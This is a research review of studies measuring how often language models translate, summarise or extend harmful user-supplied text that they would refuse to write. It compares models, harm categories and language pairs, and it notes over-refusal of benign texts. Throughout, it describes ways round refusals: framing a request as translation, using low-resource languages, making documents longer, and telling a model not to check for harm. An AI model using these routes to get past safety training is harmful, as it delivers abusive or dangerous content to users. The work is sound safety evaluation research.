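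Another possible explanation for GPT-5.2 is that OpenAI meant it to do this. OpenAI's October 2025 exception for user-supplied text covers both translation and summary. But the rate of harmful responses also rose on tasks that the exception doesn't seem to cover. When asked to extend the supplied texts, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response 35.4 per cent of the time, against 12.0 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. When asked for suggestions on spreading the content, it did so 17.9 per cent of the time, against 5.1 per cent. Its extensions also kept less closely to the user's text than those of any other model in the study, with an average closeness score of 4.1 out of 5, so it was adding more material of its own. The exception may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it. The increase was also uneven, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4 Turbo on sexual texts.

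GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have had successors, and there seem to be no published figures for how often the newer models translate harmful text. Neither group tested any of Anthropic's Claude models. Chu and colleagues' rates describe how a few models behaved in late 2025 and early 2026 at the latest, so they are weak evidence about the chatbots that people use now.

### How large the compliance gap could be

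Neither group asked its models to write the same content directly, so the translation rates only set upper limits on the compliance gap. The gap is at most 7.7 points for Llama 2 7B on Fu and colleagues' documents. For Qwen3 on Chu and colleagues' texts, it could be as large as 95.6 points, or close to zero if Qwen3 would also write nearly all of this material when asked.

In their post-writing tasks, Chu and colleagues asked models to write something new in the style of a harmful text. This is closer to a direct request than translation is, so the results give a rough idea of what the models would write on request. The rate for translation was higher than the rate for same-style posts by 93.5 percentage points for Qwen3, 68.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20.0 for Gemini 3 Pro.

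| Model | Translation (%) | Posts in the same style (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 95.6 | 2.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.6 | 11.2 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4 | 41.4 | 20.0 |

These differences only approximate compliance gaps, and may overstate or understate them. The posts had to be about an invented ethnic group, which suits a hateful source text much better than one about suicide or sex. A model might write harmless posts simply because the request was odd, which would make the gap look too large. But having a harmful text to imitate may lead a model to write things it would refuse to write if simply asked, which would make the gap look too small. Qwen3's figures are still so far apart that it probably has a substantial gap. Gemini 3 Pro, however, wrote new harmful posts for two texts in five, so a good part of its translation rate may reflect general permissiveness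 about this material.

A simple experiment could directly measure how much of each model's translation rate is specific to translation. Chu and colleagues already have the questions that produced their texts, and could ask the same nine models each question in traditional Chinese and label the answers with the same classifier. Fu and colleagues could run the same test with the published queries behind their documents. Either experiment would need far fewer responses than the original study.

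## Which kinds of harmful text get translated

The rates for whole models average over large differences between kinds of text. Chu and colleagues sorted their texts into the ten categories of OpenAI's moderation classifier. The table gives the average number of harmful responses per text, out of a possible nine, for all nine models together and for three of them.

| Category | Texts | Average of nine models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
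|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 93 | 4.81 | 3.61 | 6.42 | 7.19 |
| Sexual content | 220 | 3.52 | 3.70 | 2.84 | 5.09 |
| Other violence | 108 | 3.35 | 1.62 | 7.25 | 6.03 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 136 | 2.98 | 3.03 | 2.85 | 5.21 |
| Harassment with threats | 46 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 4.57 | 4.17 |
| Self-harm, general | 219 | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 225 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 2.94 | 0.61 |
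| Harassment | 53 | 1.76 | 1.11 | 3.08 | 3.96 |
| Hate with threats | 163 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 2.29 | 2.66 |
| Hate | 94 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 1.38 | 1.88 |

Graphic violence has the highest average rate of harmful responses, more than five times that of hate, which has the lowest. Even for Llama 3, the most cautious model, the 93 graphic texts led to about 60 per cent of harmful responses, though they make up 7 per cent of the set.

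Part of this order probably comes from OpenAI's definitions. A text counts as violent if it depicts death, violence or injury, so a summary of a gory text, or a story based on it, will often count too. A text counts as hate only if it expresses, incites or promotes hatred, so a summary that describes a racist argument without endorsing it may not count, even though the model accepted the request just as readily.

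A high score is also worse in some categories than in others. Newspapers and novels often depict violence, and people expect translators to handle it. The stated-intent category covers texts in which someone says they are harming themselves or plan to, and a relative or helpline volunteer might badly need such a text translated.

### Different models, different weak spots

GPT-5.2's highest score was for violence without graphic detail (7.25), while Vicuna's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's were for sexual content (6.42 and 6.09). Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.03 on violence. It scored only 0.61 on instructions for self-harm, lower than GPT-4 Turbo's score, but 5.21 on texts in which the speaker states an intent to self-harm. It seems to make a sensible distinction between a person's account of their own distress and a set of directions. GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on both kinds of self-harm text.

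GPT-5.2 gave more harmful responses overall than GPT-4 Turbo. The two violence categories contain 15 per cent of the texts but account for half of the increase, and instructions for self-harm account for about another quarter. On the other two self-harm categories, GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than GPT-4 Turbo.

A model's overall average therefore depends on the mix of texts. Self-harm makes up 43 per cent of Chu and colleagues' set, which lowers Gemini 3 Pro's average because it scores low on instructions. If every category counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro would move from fourth-highest to second-highest of the nine models, with 3.89 harmful responses per text. It would pass GPT-3.5 Turbo (3.62) and Vicuna (3.39) and trail only Qwen3 (4.05).

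### Translation on its own

These scores cover nine tasks, so they may not show which texts a model will translate. Chu and colleagues also broke the results down by category and task together. They singled out translating graphic violence as especially risky and found much lower rates when models wrote new posts based on hateful or harassing texts. This is roughly what the separate averages would predict.

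Qwen3's results suggest that the category matters much less for translation than for the other tasks, at least in a permissive model. The classifier flagged Qwen3's translations of 95.6 per cent of the texts, all but about 60. Even if all 60 were hate texts, it must have flagged translations of the other 34 in that category. Qwen3 averaged 5.98 flagged responses per text on graphic violence and 1.72 on hate. Translation can account for at most 0.64 of that 4.26 difference, so at least about 85 per cent of it must come from the other eight tasks.

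The category matters more for cautious models. A model's translation rate for a category can't be higher than its total score for the nine tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.24 on hate, so the classifier flagged its translations of at most 23 of the 94 texts. Llama 2 scored zero on hate, so the classifier flagged none of its translations of those texts.

Gemini 3 Pro's score on hate is even weaker evidence about translation. Its harmful responses to hate texts had an average groundedness score of 3.43, well below the average for translations. Gemini must have added much of the harmful material itself, in tasks that asked it to write something new.

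### Is hate really the best protected category?

Chu and colleagues' hand labels give a different result for hate, the category that looks best protected. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to check the safety of the 94 hate texts before translating them, 27.7 per cent of its responses were harmful, a reported fall of 72.3 points. The rate without that instruction was therefore 100 per cent, meaning that the model translated every text.

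Under the automatic labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.32 on the same texts. For the two results to agree, translation would have to account for 1.00 of that, leaving 0.32 for the other eight tasks. Over all ten categories, those eight tasks produced 3.24 harmful responses per text. Both results could be right if GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote almost nothing hateful except in translation, but it seems more likely that the classifier missed some of the hateful translations.

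The classifier flagged nearly all of Qwen3's translations, so it can generally detect harmful Chinese, but it may be less sensitive to hate. Chu and colleagues began with 250 texts in each category and kept those that the classifier flagged, which left 225 on self-harm instructions and 220 on sex, but only 94 on hate and 53 on harassment. Either the uncensored model wrote milder texts about hate, or the classifier has a higher threshold for it. Either way, more of the hate texts probably scored just above the threshold, so a slightly milder translation could fall below it.

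Newer models also translated hateful text in a later test with a safeguard classifier in place. GPT-5.2 translated 90 of the 94 texts and Qwen3 translated 92, again according to human labels. Each hateful text was part of a longer document, and models refuse less often when only part of a document is harmful, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for the hateful texts alone.

So cautious models guard well against hate speech, while permissive ones hardly guard against it at all, at least in translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, adds some support for the finding about cautious models. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B, a later relative of the cautious Llama 3, refused to translate some toxic posts into English. The study deliberately didn't distinguish hate speech from other abuse, so it can't show whether hate triggered the refusals.

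Names of social groups may be one trigger for refusal. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on detoxification, which means rewriting an abusive text without the abuse. The highest refusal rate was 20.1 per cent across two collections of posts, but 32.5 per cent on a third, which names ethnic and other social groups far more often. The study suggests that these names lead models to overestimate the harm. If the same happens in translation, cautious models may refuse hateful texts partly because group names are easy to spot, and might more often translate hateful texts that name no group.

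### Severity

Llama 2 was much less likely to translate the most toxic of Fu and colleagues' documents than the least toxic, and toxicity had a larger relative effect on translation than on any other task. The 7B model was about eight times as likely to translate a document from the least toxic group as one from the most toxic, but only about twice as likely to summarise it. The drop in percentage points was larger for summaries (from 39.0% to 17.4%) because the model summarised many more documents to begin with.

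Fu and colleagues call the two groups "most harmful" and "least harmful", but they ranked the documents with Detoxify, a tool that measures how abusive a text sounds and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. They give bomb-making as an example of a more harmful subject than fake customer reviews, but a calm technical account of bomb-making might well score lower than an angry fake review. Their result therefore shows that Llama 2 reacts to abusive language, but not whether it reacts to danger.

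Chu and colleagues' results by category seem to show the opposite. Hate texts with threats scored higher than those without for all nine models, and graphic violence scored higher than other violence for eight of the nine. The most likely explanation is again the difference in measures, because an extreme text can stay above the classifier's threshold even after a model shortens or softens it. A model could therefore refuse extreme texts more often and still have a higher score for them.

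### What filters block in ordinary texts

Filters also block harmless documents, and the blocked passages show which subjects a company's system treats as dangerous. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war in Austria, sentence by sentence. After two attempts, 174 of 755 sentences remained untranslated. Google's filter scores each request for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and one sentence can trigger several of these. Tekgürler's counts add up to 130 blocked sentences flagged for harassment, 58 for hate speech, 50 for sexual content and 41 for dangerous content.

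Flags for sexual content clustered where Osman Agha describes his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman, while sentences flagged for hate speech, harassment and danger together were most common around his capture and escape. Tekgürler also tried a published German translation of the memoir. Harassment was again the most frequent flag, with 184 of the 327 blocked sentences, but sexual content was a closer second, with 138.

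None of the filter's four categories is specifically for violence, which might help explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored so high on violence in Chu and colleagues' tests. According to Tekgürler, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 also puts promoting self-harm in the same category as instruction in harmful activities, which would fit Gemini 3 Pro's low score on self-harm instructions. These explanations are guesses, since the two studies used different generations of Gemini, and GPT-5.2 also scored high on violence without Google's categories.

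Blocks are much rarer in everyday text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that, when translating a standard set of test sentences, GPT-3.5 returned nothing 0.55 per cent of the time and Google's PaLM-2 0.12 per cent. The blocked sentences touched on racial stereotypes, sex, manslaughter, drugs or explosives. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a filter stopped 10 of 17,495 translations from African American English into standard American English, mostly because of violent insults or sexual content that referred to minors. Chu and colleagues did not test sexual material about children, so their ranking omits the category where companies' rules are strictest.

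### The gap around hazardous instructions

Chu and colleagues used ten categories, none of them for weapons, drugs, or chemical and biological hazards. Most of the texts they tested belong to categories of opinion, threat or description. Self-harm, with 225 texts, a sixth of the total, is the only category that OpenAI defines by instructions or advice.

Self-harm instructions are the closest thing in the study to a test of hazardous instructions, and scores on them range from 0.01 for Llama 3 to 4.88 for Vicuna. GPT-5.2 scored higher on these instructions than on general texts about self-harm (2.94 against 1.86), while Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower (0.61 against 2.05). So even for self-harm, models are not consistently more careful with instructions than with other text, and a model's record on self-harm may be a poor predictor of how it handles a recipe for a poison.

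Technical instructions often use neutral language. If models react mainly to abusive words, as Llama 2 seems to, they may translate a laboratory protocol that they would refuse if it were full of insults. But developers have trained models heavily to refuse questions about weapons, and some of that caution may carry over to translating texts about them.

Fu and colleagues' documents come closer to the missing material because some came from questions about bomb-making, but the study doesn't report rates by type of harm. Each document came from a known question, so sorting the existing results by subject would be easy, though they would still cover only Llama 2, an old and unusually cautious model.

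The other figures concern text that mentions dangerous things, not instructions for making them. *MultiSlav* found that a news sentence about an exploding flat can trigger a filter. A prisoner's account of a battle can also trigger one. These cases are weak evidence of whether a manual would be translated. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), which describes building a training set, notes that language models often refuse to translate unsafe questions and answers, but it gives no rate or breakdown by subject.

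Company policies don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's October 2025 exception for user-supplied text would generally cover hazardous instructions. Google's list of harmful content includes instruction in harmful activities but, as Tekgürler describes it, doesn't distinguish between writing such instructions and translating them.

Measuring this properly would also need a judge who knows the chemistry. A classifier that looks for hate, sex and violence could easily pass a neutral description of a chemical process, and even a reader fluent in both languages might miss a changed quantity or a mistranslated reagent. Such an error could make the translation useless or more dangerous to someone trying to follow it.

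## Language pairs and the direction of translation

Both main studies of harmful translation had models translate only from English into Chinese. Their results can't show whether a model would be as likely to translate the same texts into Swahili, or from Chinese into English. English and Chinese also have far more training text than most languages, so the results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in languages with little training text.

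No published study seems to have tested the same harmful texts across several language pairs in both directions. The closest evidence comes from researchers who recorded refusals while translating ordinary or abusive text for other reasons. Other researchers have asked models harmful questions in languages other than English. Their results show how far refusals carry over from one language to another, though they don't involve translation.

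### Where language can change the outcome

A translation request can involve three languages, because the user may write the instruction in a language that is neither the source nor the target. Fu and colleagues wrote their instructions in English, but a Hindi speaker who wants to read an English document would probably write the instruction in Hindi.

A model has to understand a harmful text well enough to recognise the harm before it can refuse to translate it. If the source is in a low-resource language, the model may miss the harm and translate the text. But a model that understands the text too poorly to see the danger will probably also translate it badly, which partly offsets the failure to refuse. This is less true of strong models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to state in English what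 a harmful request was aiming at. Their four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, got 99.2 per cent of the English requests right, but only between 10 and 48 per cent in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The larger models got between 60 and 95 per cent right in those languages, so they could often have translated such a text with some accuracy.

Whether a model refuses to translate a harmful text depends on how closely the request resembles the examples it learned to refuse. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), developers usually train and test refusals in English first. A harmful text in Somali may therefore fail to trigger a refusal even if the model understands it. When the model translates from English into Somali, the harmful text is as familiar as it would be in any English conversation, and only the language of the answer is unusual.

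A model translating from English into a low-resource language is well placed to recognise harm in the source, but its translation may be garbled or slip back into English. In the other direction, the output will be fluent English but may be wrong wherever the model misread the source.

A safeguard classifier may screen the input, the output or both. Classifiers miss more harm in other languages than in English, so a company that screened only the source text or only the translation would be better protected when that text was in English. In a translation from Swahili into Igbo, neither text is in English, so even screening both would be less reliable.

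A low-resource language makes refusal less likely when it is the source. When it is the target, it should mainly affect the quality of the translation, although it could also make refusal less likely.

### Refusals in translation tests

*MultiSlav*, a comparison of systems that translate between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, gives the clearest example of a text that was translated into one language but blocked in another. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" came out correctly in Polish, but a content filter stopped the translation into Czech. The English was the same both times, so the source text alone can't explain the difference. The filter may have scored the Czech output as more dangerous than the Polish. The difference may also have been chance, since the researchers don't report repeating the request.

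The test set behind this example had 997 sentences in each of five languages, which gives 20 directions and 19,940 requests per system. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of them. Each sentence came up 20 times, so the blanks must involve at least six different sentences, and more if the filter blocked a sentence in only some directions. The researchers confirm that blocking depended on the direction as well as the sentence, but they don't give counts for each direction. The sentences were ordinary prose, and the blocked ones were probably close to the filter's threshold, where a small difference in wording can change the result. An openly harmful text might be so far above the threshold that the language would make little difference.

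Tekgürler's work on Osman Agha's memoir also compares the same content in two source languages. Google's filter blocked nearly twice as many sentences of the published German translation as of the original. This would fit a filter that detects more in a language it handles well, but the two versions may divide the text into sentences differently, so the counts are not directly comparable as rates.

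In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched the outputs of eight language models from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, for responses that were not plain translations. The models had translated English texts into Chinese, German, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Czech, Spanish and Hindi. GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused fairly consistently across languages, while Mistral Large, Phi-3 Medium and Command R+ would refuse in one language and translate in another.

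These refusals were for harmful text, text that looked copyrighted, and strings such as web addresses, emojis and code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to safety and copyright concerns, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large mostly refused text that wasn't natural language. About 68 per cent of the refusals were for social media posts and 3 per cent were for news.

Briakou and colleagues also give the share of source texts for which at least one of the eight models did something other than translate. The share was 5 per cent for German, 7 per cent for Russian, 10 per cent for Spanish, Ukrainian and Hindi, and 13 per cent for Czech. These figures include translations with added commentary, so they are upper limits on the share of texts that at least one model refused. They don't clearly follow the amount of text available in each language, since Hindi has the same share as Spanish.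 But none of the eight languages is low-resource in the way Somali or Igbo is. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the responses, and about one label in ten was wrong, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

All of this evidence except *MultiSlav* and the memoir concerns translation out of English. *Translate, then Detect* covers translation into English. It used Llama 3.1 8B to translate social media posts and comments from 17 languages so that an English classifier could check them for abuse. The model refused to translate some of them, so it could recognise abuse in languages other than English and refuse because of it. A modest amount of further training on translation examples removed most of these refusals, and refusals fell in all 17 languages. In a sample of the refused posts that people checked by hand, the retrained model translated every one.

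It's harder to tell which source languages the model refused most often. According to the study's text, refusals were rarer in languages with more training text, but they also fell more in those languages after retraining. A refusal rate can't fall by more points than it had to begin with, so these statements are hard to reconcile unless the second refers to a relative fall. The automatic refusal detector was also much less reliable for some languages. When people checked a sample of what it had flagged, all of the German and Thai cases were real refusals, but only 75 per cent of the Malayalam cases and 40 per cent of the Levantine Arabic ones were. If that sample is typical, the measured refusal rate for Levantine Arabic is two and a half times the true rate.

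The posts came from ten collections, most of which covered a single language. The Russian comments and the German tweets differ in subject and severity as well as language, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about any one language.

Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, ran into the same difficulty. They had Llama 3.1 8B translate four collections of informal online writing, one from English into French, one from English into German, and two from French into English. With a plain instruction, the model refused at most 3 per cent of any collection. With added instructions on style, refusals rose to as much as 8 per cent on both French-to-English collections, but stayed at or below 4 per cent on the two translated from English.

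In these figures, the model refuses about twice as often when it translates into English, but Nishimwe and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts. The English-to-German collection consists of tweets about the football World Cup, and the makers of the English-to-French one had filtered out explicit material, so the texts translated from English were milder. Refusals rose when the researchers added style instructions, probably because those instructions all told the model to keep any swearing. Milder texts are a plausible explanation for the difference, but the design can't rule out an effect of direction, because no text was translated in both directions.

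Another model in the same study, Gemma 2 9B, tended to replace swearing with milder words when translating both from French into English and from English into German. This softening could vary with the language pair even if refusals did not, so it is also worth comparing.

### Harmful questions in other languages

Tests of direct requests in several languages are more numerous and better controlled than the translation tests, but they are only indirect evidence about translation.

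Dahir asked four open models 100 harmful questions in English and again in Somali, using translations he had checked as a native speaker. He used another model to sort the responses into refusals, harmful answers and responses too unclear to be either.

| Model | Refused in English (%) | Refused in Somali (%) | Answered in Somali (%) | Unclear in Somali (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
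| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Refusals fell sharply in Somali for every model, but harmful answers rose much less. The rate of harmful answers stayed at 4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and fell from 17 per cent to 4 per cent for Aya 23. Most of the Somali responses were off the subject, incoherent or in the wrong language. Of the 30 counted as harmful answers, Dahir judged only nine to be coherent Somali passages, all from Gemma.

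Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma answered 32 per cent of them helpfully, and none of the others did so for more than 2 per cent. So the missing refusals reflect the models' poor Somali as much as their safety training. If one of these models translated a harmful text into Somali, the result would probably be of little use to anyone. Translation out of Somali might work better, since the model would be writing in English, but he didn't test that. These models are small, and the largest current ones probably write much better Somali.

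Nawal and colleagues come closer to translation, because they changed the language of each part of the conversation separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that contained direct help with the harmful aim. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. The researchers first translated only the request, and then only the page. In a third test, they again translated only the page, but told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. Each change has a rough counterpart in a translation request. The table gives the results for the four models that can't be downloaded, which are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

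| What changed | Counterpart in translation | Share of answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | Language of the instruction | Rose from 46.5% to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and to 60.7% in four lower-resource languages |
| Language of the page | Source language | Fell by 3.1 points on average |
| Required language of the answer | Target language | Rose from 50.3% to 57.4% |

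The language of the request had the largest effect. The ten models also fetched the page more often when the request was not in English, on average for 67.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 46.9 per cent in English. This makes the first row of the table harder to interpret, because the models were answering a different set of requests in each language. But among the requests that a model had accepted in both languages, harmful answers were still between 19 and 39 percentage points more common outside English.

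Translating the page made almost no difference. The models nearly always went on answering in English, so this condition resembles translation into English, with a foreign text going in and English coming out. (Two other models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, ran with different limits on the English and translated pages, so their results for this condition aren't comparable.)

Harmful answers rose by 12.3 points (95 per cent interval 9.2 to 15.5) when the models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi instead of English. For Igbo and Swahili the rise was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. That average includes a large fall for GPT-4.1 in Swahili, while the other three models became somewhat more harmful. About half of the answers that turned harmful had been refusals in English.

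If these results carry over to translation, the target language should matter more than the source, and a well-resourced language such as Chinese would raise compliance more than a rare one. English into Chinese, the direction Fu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues used, would then be one of the more permissive, and the same models might refuse more often when translating the same texts from Chinese into English. There are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over fully, though. The users in this experiment stated a harmful aim, whereas a plain translation request contains none. The models also had to compose an answer, and could draw on their own knowledge as well as the page. Finally, no test required a Chinese answer from an English page, which would be the closest match to translating English into Chinese.

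In the smaller models, by contrast, the rate of harmful answers fell by 13.3 points when they had to answer in Igbo or Swahili instead of English. The researchers had another model sort the harmless answers in those two languages and found that only about 18 per cent were real refusals. Nearly all the rest either cited the language as the problem or were unusable.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

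All of these studies change something else along with the language pair, or leave out translation. A better experiment would use the same harmful texts in every language. For example, professional translators could translate a set of English texts into Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Somali, and each model would translate every text in all 20 directions between the five languages, as in *MultiSlav*.

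With r(s→t) as the refusal rate from source s to target t, the comparisons are simple. The difference between r(Chinese→English) and r(Somali→English) is the effect of the source, because the target is the same in both. The difference between r(English→Chinese) and r(English→Somali) is the effect of the target. And comparing r(English→Somali) with r(Somali→English) gives the effect of direction for that pair. If the source and the target act independently, then

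r(s→t) ≈ m + a(s) + b(t)

where m is an overall average, a(s) is the effect of the source and b(t) the effect of the target. Nine numbers would then be enough to predict all 20 rates: the average, four source effects and four target effects, measured relative to the other languages. Wherever the prediction failed, something about the particular pair would matter, such as a filter that reacts to one language's word for an explosion.

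The experiment would need about 470 texts, each from a different question, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the two directions at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This assumes that a model refuses 5 per cent more of the texts in one direction than in the other, and that the outcome differs between the directions for 15 per cent of texts. The 470 texts would require 9,400 responses per model, fewer than the 12,213 that Chu and colleagues collected from each of their models.

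Several additions would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers would need to include harmless texts of similar difficulty in every direction because, as Dahir's harmless questions showed, a model that can't write Somali will fail on harmful and harmless texts alike. They would also need to repeat each request a few times, to avoid mistaking chance for an effect of language, and have people who read both languages check a sample of the translations. Asking for the same content directly in each target language would give a compliance gap for every language as well as a translation rate. Researchers should also repeat part of the test with the instruction in the target language, since Nawal and colleagues found that the language of the request mattered most.

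An easier first step would be to use existing translations. Qwen3 produced Chinese translations of about 1,300 of Chu and colleagues' texts that the classifier flagged as harmful. The researchers could ask the same nine models to translate these into English and compare the results with those from the original direction. Machine-translated Chinese probably keeps some English phrasing, so this test would be less demanding than one with texts people wrote in Chinese.

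## Why models translate text they would refuse to write

Researchers and developers have given several reasons why a model might translate text it would refuse to write. Its safety training may have included too few translation requests. It may be able to recognise harmful text but not check for it while translating. It may be more cautious about what it writes from its own knowledge than about what a user supplies. Or its developer may have intended it to translate such text. More than one reason can apply to the same model, and the main one may differ between models.

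### Too few translations in safety training

Fu and colleagues think models do this because instruction tuning includes plenty of translation while safety training consists mostly of questions, but they acknowledge having no direct way to measure this imbalance.

The most direct evidence is still that Chu and colleagues found no translation examples in the 500 hh-rlhf samples they read. If they drew the samples at random, they would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding none (0.994^500) even if translation made up 0.6 per cent of the collection, so the true share could be that high. In a collection of 100,000 samples, that would be 600 translation examples. Even 600 might matter, since Fu and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred training examples undid a model's safety training.

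The collection is also only loosely connected to the models in the study, because it comes from Anthropic and neither group tested Anthropic's models. Other developers may have used it, but few would have relied on it alone.

Fu and colleagues also ran an indirect test. Safety training mostly uses short prompts, so a model that learned caution from them might be less cautious with long documents. They compared the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails with the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 chosen at random. In most tasks, the model processed the long documents most often. The exceptions were restoring capital letters and writing the next sentence, two tasks they think are rare in instruction tuning.

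This fits their argument, but long answers may also differ from short ones in subject, or in how concentrated the harmful material is. Chu and colleagues avoided that problem by repeating the same text to make it longer. Length made little difference for four of the six models they tested, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced harmful translations more often, but only when the input was very long. Length may therefore matter for the Llama models that Fu and colleagues studied but not be a general cause.

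A bigger difficulty is that Llama 2 refused to translate harmful documents more often than it refused any other task involving them. If the imbalance in instruction tuning explained which tasks models comply with, translation should have been among the tasks it refused least. The smaller version restored capital letters about twice as often as it translated, even though it had probably had far less practice at restoring them. Meta may have included translation in Llama 2's safety training, which would reconcile the explanation with these results, but it has not released the data needed to check.

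Changes in training provide better evidence. In *Translate, then Detect*, extra translation examples removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, while the training in *Cross-Task Defense* made models more cautious with harmful documents. Vicuna and Llama 2 behaved very differently despite sharing a base model. These results are strong evidence that a model's willingness to translate harmful text depends on its training examples, but weaker evidence that a shortage of examples is an oversight, because a developer could choose the same mix on purpose.

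Chu and colleagues also suggest that developers may have put capability ahead of caution about supplied text, since earlier research had found a trade-off between the two. They think training may also explain some half-refusals, in which a model apologises and then offers a milder but still harmful version. The people who compared answers during training may have preferred refusals that came with an alternative over plain refusals, so models may have learned always to offer something.

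### Recognising harm without checking for it

A model might have learned to recognise hateful text and still translate it, because a translation request doesn't prompt it to check for hate. An experiment by Chu and colleagues tests this idea. They told six models to check 94 hateful texts before translating them, and also tried a plain translation request and an instruction not to check.

When told to first check whether a text was harmful, Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo each gave harmful responses for fewer than 5 per cent of the 94 texts (at most 4). GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful responses fell from all 94 to 26. Every model acted in line with its own verdict in more than 93.5 per cent of cases, refusing to translate texts it had called harmful and translating those it had called safe.

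These figures also show that failing to check for harm is only part of the problem. At most 6 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 94 verdicts could have contradicted its actions. If its 26 harmful responses were all translations, at least 20 must have followed a verdict that the text was safe. In that case, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to recognise about a fifth of the hateful texts even when told to look for harm.

For the other five models, the drop suggests that they could recognise the harm all along, but it could also have happened because an instruction to check implies that the user would accept a refusal.

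The instruction not to check gives some idea of how much such hints matter. It made little difference for most models, but GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful responses for 22 more texts than with the plain request. The instruction may have stopped the model from checking some texts unasked, or the model may have taken it as a sign that the user didn't want a refusal. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because each instruction changes both what the model does and what it can infer about the user.

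The high match rate doesn't resolve this either. A model that writes "this text is harmful" will tend to stay consistent with that verdict in the rest of its response, whatever led to it. The match shows that the verdict affects the action, but not that the model would have reached the same verdict, even silently, during an ordinary translation.

Chu and colleagues conclude that current models can distinguish harmful from harmless content, but all 94 texts in this test were hateful. A model that called every text harmful once someone mentioned safety would have done just as well, and its verdicts would have matched its actions perfectly. Including 94 harmless texts of similar length, some on the same subjects, would have shown whether the models could tell the two apart.

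Other results, from tests that did not tell the model to check for harm, also support the idea that models often fail to notice it. Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo tended to refuse more often as harmful text took up a larger share of a document. This could partly reflect good judgement, since a careful translator might also be more lenient with a mostly harmless document. But Fu and colleagues found that Llama 2 was also more likely to process a harmful document after processing another document in the same conversation, even a harmless one. They describe this as a kind of inertia, in which the model keeps answering without assessing each new text. The difference is hard to explain as a considered rule about supplied text, because the harmful document had not changed.

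Failure to notice the harm therefore explains the behavior of the cautious models well, as they refuse when the harm is obvious and sometimes miss it when it isn't. It explains GPT-3.5 Turbo less well, because that model translated nearly everything, however much of the document was harmful. Chu and colleagues did not run the safety-check test on the newest models they studied (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3), so there is no comparable evidence for them.

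### Supplied text and the model's own knowledge

In a separate experiment, Chu and colleagues tested whether models are stricter about their own knowledge than about a user's text. They used the same 94 hateful texts but asked for posts about an invented character instead of translations. They told the model either to use only the supplied text or to use its own knowledge as well.

| Model | Rise in harmful responses when limited to the supplied text (percentage points) | Extra texts, out of 94 |
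|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.9 | 30 |
| Vicuna | 23.4 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 12 |
| Gemma | 8.5 | 8 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful responses under either instruction. From the other four models' results, the researchers infer that a model filters its own knowledge more strictly than material from a user. If so, translation would be the task most likely to produce harmful responses, since almost everything in a translation comes from the user. This would fit their main results, where harmful responses became less common as tasks required more from the model.

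But the model had the hateful text in front of it under both instructions. When it was allowed to use its own knowledge, it could write something bland about the character; otherwise it had little but hateful material to work with. The rise may therefore reflect the lack of harmless alternatives more than any difference in strictness. The result doesn't directly apply to translation, which never offers a harmless alternative, because a faithful translation of a hateful text is hateful regardless of where the model learned to be cautious.

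A cleaner test would keep the correct output the same and change only where the text comes from. Researchers could choose a well-known passage of historical propaganda and first confirm that the model can recite it accurately, so that failures of memory aren't mistaken for refusals. They could then ask for a translation twice, once with the passage pasted in and once with only its name. If the model refused only the second request, the source of the text would be the only likely reason.

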